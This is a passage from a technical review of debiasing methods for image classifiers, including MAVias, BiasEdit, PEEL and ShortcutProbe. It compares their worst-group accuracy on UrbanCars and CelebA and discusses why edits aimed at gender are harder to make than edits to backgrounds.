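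Kim and colleagues object that the method is designed for synthetic images, such as those in UrbanCars, whose parts are easy to replace. A photograph of a face has no separate part that contains a person's age.

### Using language models to find the biases

A developer may not know what shortcuts to expect. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *MAVias* (2025), use existing models to describe possible biases in words:

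1. An image-tagging model describes each training image with tags from a vocabulary of more than 4,000. For one photograph in a hair-colour task, these include "man", "business suit" and "tie".
2. A language model, GPT-4o, decides which tags are irrelevant to the class.
3. Another model converts the irrelevant tags into a list of numbers, and a small additional layer learns to turn that list into a score for each class, z_tag.
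4. The main network trains on the sum z_main + z_tag, where z_main is its own score.

This works on the same principle as BAdd but uses descriptions instead of bias labels. An extra loss term, ½(‖z_main‖ − λ‖z_tag‖)², keeps the sizes of the two scores in proportion so that neither dominates. After training, the classifier uses only z_main.

Sarridis and colleagues report that MAVias reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.7% on CelebA and 84.4% on UrbanCars. Just Train Twice, the best of the five other methods they tested, reached 31.5% and 69.0%. These figures are not comparable with the usual worst-group results, because the researchers formed the groups from tags instead of the benchmarks' bias labels. They split each class in two using irrelevant tags that went with higher accuracy in an ordinary classifier. MAVias trains with tags from the same source, so the test favours it. The CelebA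 task was to classify hair colour, and gender was the only deliberate bias.

*BiasEdit* also starts from descriptions but uses them to create new training images:

1. A vision-language model, which takes an image and answers in text, lists keywords for each image.
2. For each class, the method removes the name of the class itself and keeps the keywords that make the class more likely.
3. It selects the keyword with the highest *mutual information*, a measure of how much a keyword's presence or absence reduces uncertainty about the class.
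4. An image editor makes two new versions of each image. For a young woman in an age-recognition task, it might create a young man and an old woman, each with the matching label.
5. An ordinary classifier trains on the original and edited images together.

The third step prevents the method from choosing rare keywords. Suppose half of 1,000 people are smiling, and the keyword "woman" applies to 95% of those who smile and 5% of those who don't. The keyword then provides 0.71 bits of information about whether a person is smiling, out of a possible 1. A keyword that applies to only one smiling person passes the second step but provides about 0.001 bits. Without the third step, the method chose "snacks" as the bias for young faces and "brazil" for old ones.

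Removing the class name brings outside knowledge into this method. The statistics cannot distinguish a bias from a visible part of the core feature whose name differs from the class name. For example, if "teeth" were the most informative keyword for smiling, the method could wrongly label it a bias.

In the paper's test with smiling as the target and gender and age as biases, the method found both biases. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% with ordinary training to 63.4%, while in-distribution accuracy hardly changed (96.6% and 96.5%). The next-best method reached 53.8% on the worst group but only 79.6% in distribution. The paper doesn't identify the worst group, but if the groups combine smiling, gender and age, the method must be at least 63.4% accurate on the fully conflicting ones.

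Editing existing photographs also worked better than generating new ones from descriptions. In a test with age as the target and gender as the only bias, generated faces lowered the average of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images from 68.6% to 62.0%, while edited faces raised it to 80.7%. This is probably because descriptions leave out details such as pose and camera angle, which editing can preserve.

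### Testing which edits matter

PEEL, from Alavi, tests whether an edit affects the classifier before using it in training. The name stands for propose, edit, evaluate and learn:

1. Propose several kinds of edit, such as changing the background.
2. Apply each kind to images outside the training set. A separate model, the validator, rejects edits that seem to change the correct answer.
3. Measure how much each kind changes the classifier's margin on average. Keep it if the change is clearly larger than for harmless edits, such as mirroring the image.
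4. Check 50 accepted edits of each remaining kind. Discard the kind if the true share of bad edits could plausibly exceed 15%.
5. Retrain the classifier on edited images and repeat until no new edit passes the test.

Measuring margins is important when there are many shortcuts. In the cat-and-dog test with eight shortcuts, the version that measured margins found all eight, while a version that checked only for changed answers found none in three of five runs.

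A developer can supply the list of edits, or a program can derive it from the classifier's mistakes. In the automatic version, a vision-language model describes images that are misclassified or difficult for the classifier, and those it classifies most confidently. Language models turn the differences between the two sets of descriptions into hypotheses, for example that rural landscapes are more common in the difficult images of urban cars.

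The table gives worst-group accuracies from Alavi's experiments. An exact edit replaces one part of an image that the researcher stored separately, while a generated edit comes from an image-editing model.

| Method | UrbanCars | CelebA (blond hair) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| PEEL, developer's list, exact edits | 94.1% | not available |
| PEEL, automatic hypotheses, exact edits | 94.1% | not available |
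| PEEL, automatic hypotheses, generated edits | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| ShortcutProbe | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR), with bias labels | 86.9% | 89.9% |

With exact edits, covering both biases almost solves UrbanCars. Accuracy with the developer's list was 97.8% even when both biases conflicted. The automatic version did just as well, but its task was easier than finding unknown biases in a new dataset, because the language model had to match its hypotheses to a short list of available edits (changing the background, the object or a watermark) that already included the right ones.

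Generated edits were less effective mainly because they often failed to change the shortcut. In the UrbanCars tests, none of the 2,654 accepted edits damaged the car, but only 28% to 43% changed the type of background. Some edits had other aims, so the true success rate for changing the background is higher. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over three runs.

The average of 42.8% on CelebA mostly reflects ordinary training. In two of the three runs, no edit passed every check, so the procedure returned the ERM network unchanged. The third run used edits and scored 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits.

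*ShortcutProbe* (2025), by Zheng, Ye and Zhang, did much better on CelebA without editing any images. It searches an ordinary network's features for directions that represent shortcuts, then retrains the last layer to rely on them less. It needs class labels for additional images but no bias labels. But on Spawrious, a test of recognising dog breeds against misleading backgrounds, it did no better than ERM (both 55.1%), while PEEL with generated edits reached 73.2%.

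### Why gender is harder to edit than a background

An editor can repaint the background behind a car without changing the car, because the two occupy different parts of the image. Gender is harder to edit separately because its signs are spread over the whole face and hair. When the target is hair colour, leaving the hair unedited preserves its colour but also its length and style, which are clues to gender. Editing the hair removes those clues but may change its colour. Gender would probably be even harder to separate from high cheekbones, because changing the shape of a face to alter its apparent gender can also change its cheekbones.

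Alavi's results show this difficulty, with the validator accepting only 13% to 25% of the edits on CelebA, compared with 81% to 85% on UrbanCars. In one run, the hypothesis "the photograph shows a man" passed the margin test, but the later check found that 11 of 33 edits had changed the hair colour or the person's identity. PEEL discarded this type of edit and kept two others, one that added or removed a beard and one that involved a sports stadium. Alavi suggests that editing beards may also have affected the hair, but did not test this.

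Better image editors may reduce the problem. Alavi used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and InstructPix2Pix, both several years old. *BiasEdit* mainly uses a newer editor, Step1X-Edit, and reports better results with it than with InstructPix2Pix. Its target attribute, smiling, is also easier to preserve than hair colour when an editor changes someone's apparent gender.

### How bad edits mislead training

Suppose an editor turns a blond woman into a man but also darkens the hair, and the validator accepts the result. The image is still labelled "blond", so the classifier learns from it that dark hair can mean "blond". If many edits do this, hair colour becomes a less reliable clue, and the classifier relies more on any shortcut that the edits left unchanged.

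Alavi calculates how many bad edits the simplified additive model can tolerate. With two equally common classes, the model classifies every group correctly if the share of bad edits is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where p is the core feature's reliability, R is the total salience of the shortcuts that the edits don't cover, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). If the core feature is 98% reliable and the edits cover every shortcut, R is zero and the limit is 50%. If one shortcut with a reliability of 95% remains uncovered, the limit falls to (0.98 − 0.95) / 0.96, or about 3%.

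In an extreme case, the core feature and an uncovered shortcut both predict every label perfectly. If one bad edit then makes the core feature wrong for a single image, the shortcut is still right for all of them, and the max-margin solution can ignore the core feature completely. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.

This extreme result requires a perfect shortcut, because even one genuine image that conflicts with it can restore some weight to the core feature. MultiCelebA has thousands of images that conflict with gender or age. In Alavi's experiments with deep networks, larger shares of bad edits caused the damage. On the bird photographs, when the edits covered the background but not the watermark, making 5% of the edits bad lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

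Validators can miss many bad edits. When InstructPix2Pix edited UrbanCars images without protection for the car, it altered the car in 81% of the edits the validator accepted. PEEL adds a check meant to catch such failures, and leaving it out reduced worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 98.2% to 85.6%.

### What each method needs to know

UrbanCars allows the broadest comparison on a fully conflicting group. ERM's accuracy on this group differed by about 9 points between Li and colleagues' experiments and Alavi's, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

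| Method | What it needs or assumes | UrbanCars accuracy, both biases conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Networks learn shortcuts before the core feature | 34.0% |
| DebiAN | Uneven performance within a class reveals a bias | 29.0% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | The kinds of shortcut, and an edit for each | 90.8% |
| MAVias | A language model can recognise irrelevant features | not reported for this group |
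| *BiasEdit* | Informative keywords other than the class name are biases, and an editor can change them | not tested |
| PEEL, developer's list | A list of edits that includes the right ones and leaves the answer unchanged | 97.8% |
| ShortcutProbe | Shortcuts appear as directions in the network's features | 91.4% |

Of these methods, only Learning from Failure and DebiAN have results for the fully conflicting group of MultiCelebA. The high accuracies on UrbanCars therefore do not show how well the other methods would classify cheekbones without relying on gender and age.

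Some of the comparisons also used bias labels indirectly. Li and colleagues chose when to stop training by measuring worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images, even for methods that train without bias labels. Kim and colleagues likewise tuned Learning from Failure and DebiAN for the worst group. A developer without bias labels could not do either of these things. Alavi tested how much labelled stopping affects Sebra, another method that trains without bias labels. On UrbanCars, Sebra's worst-group accuracy was 67.7% when labelled images determined the stopping point and 60.3% when they did not, although its results varied widely between runs.
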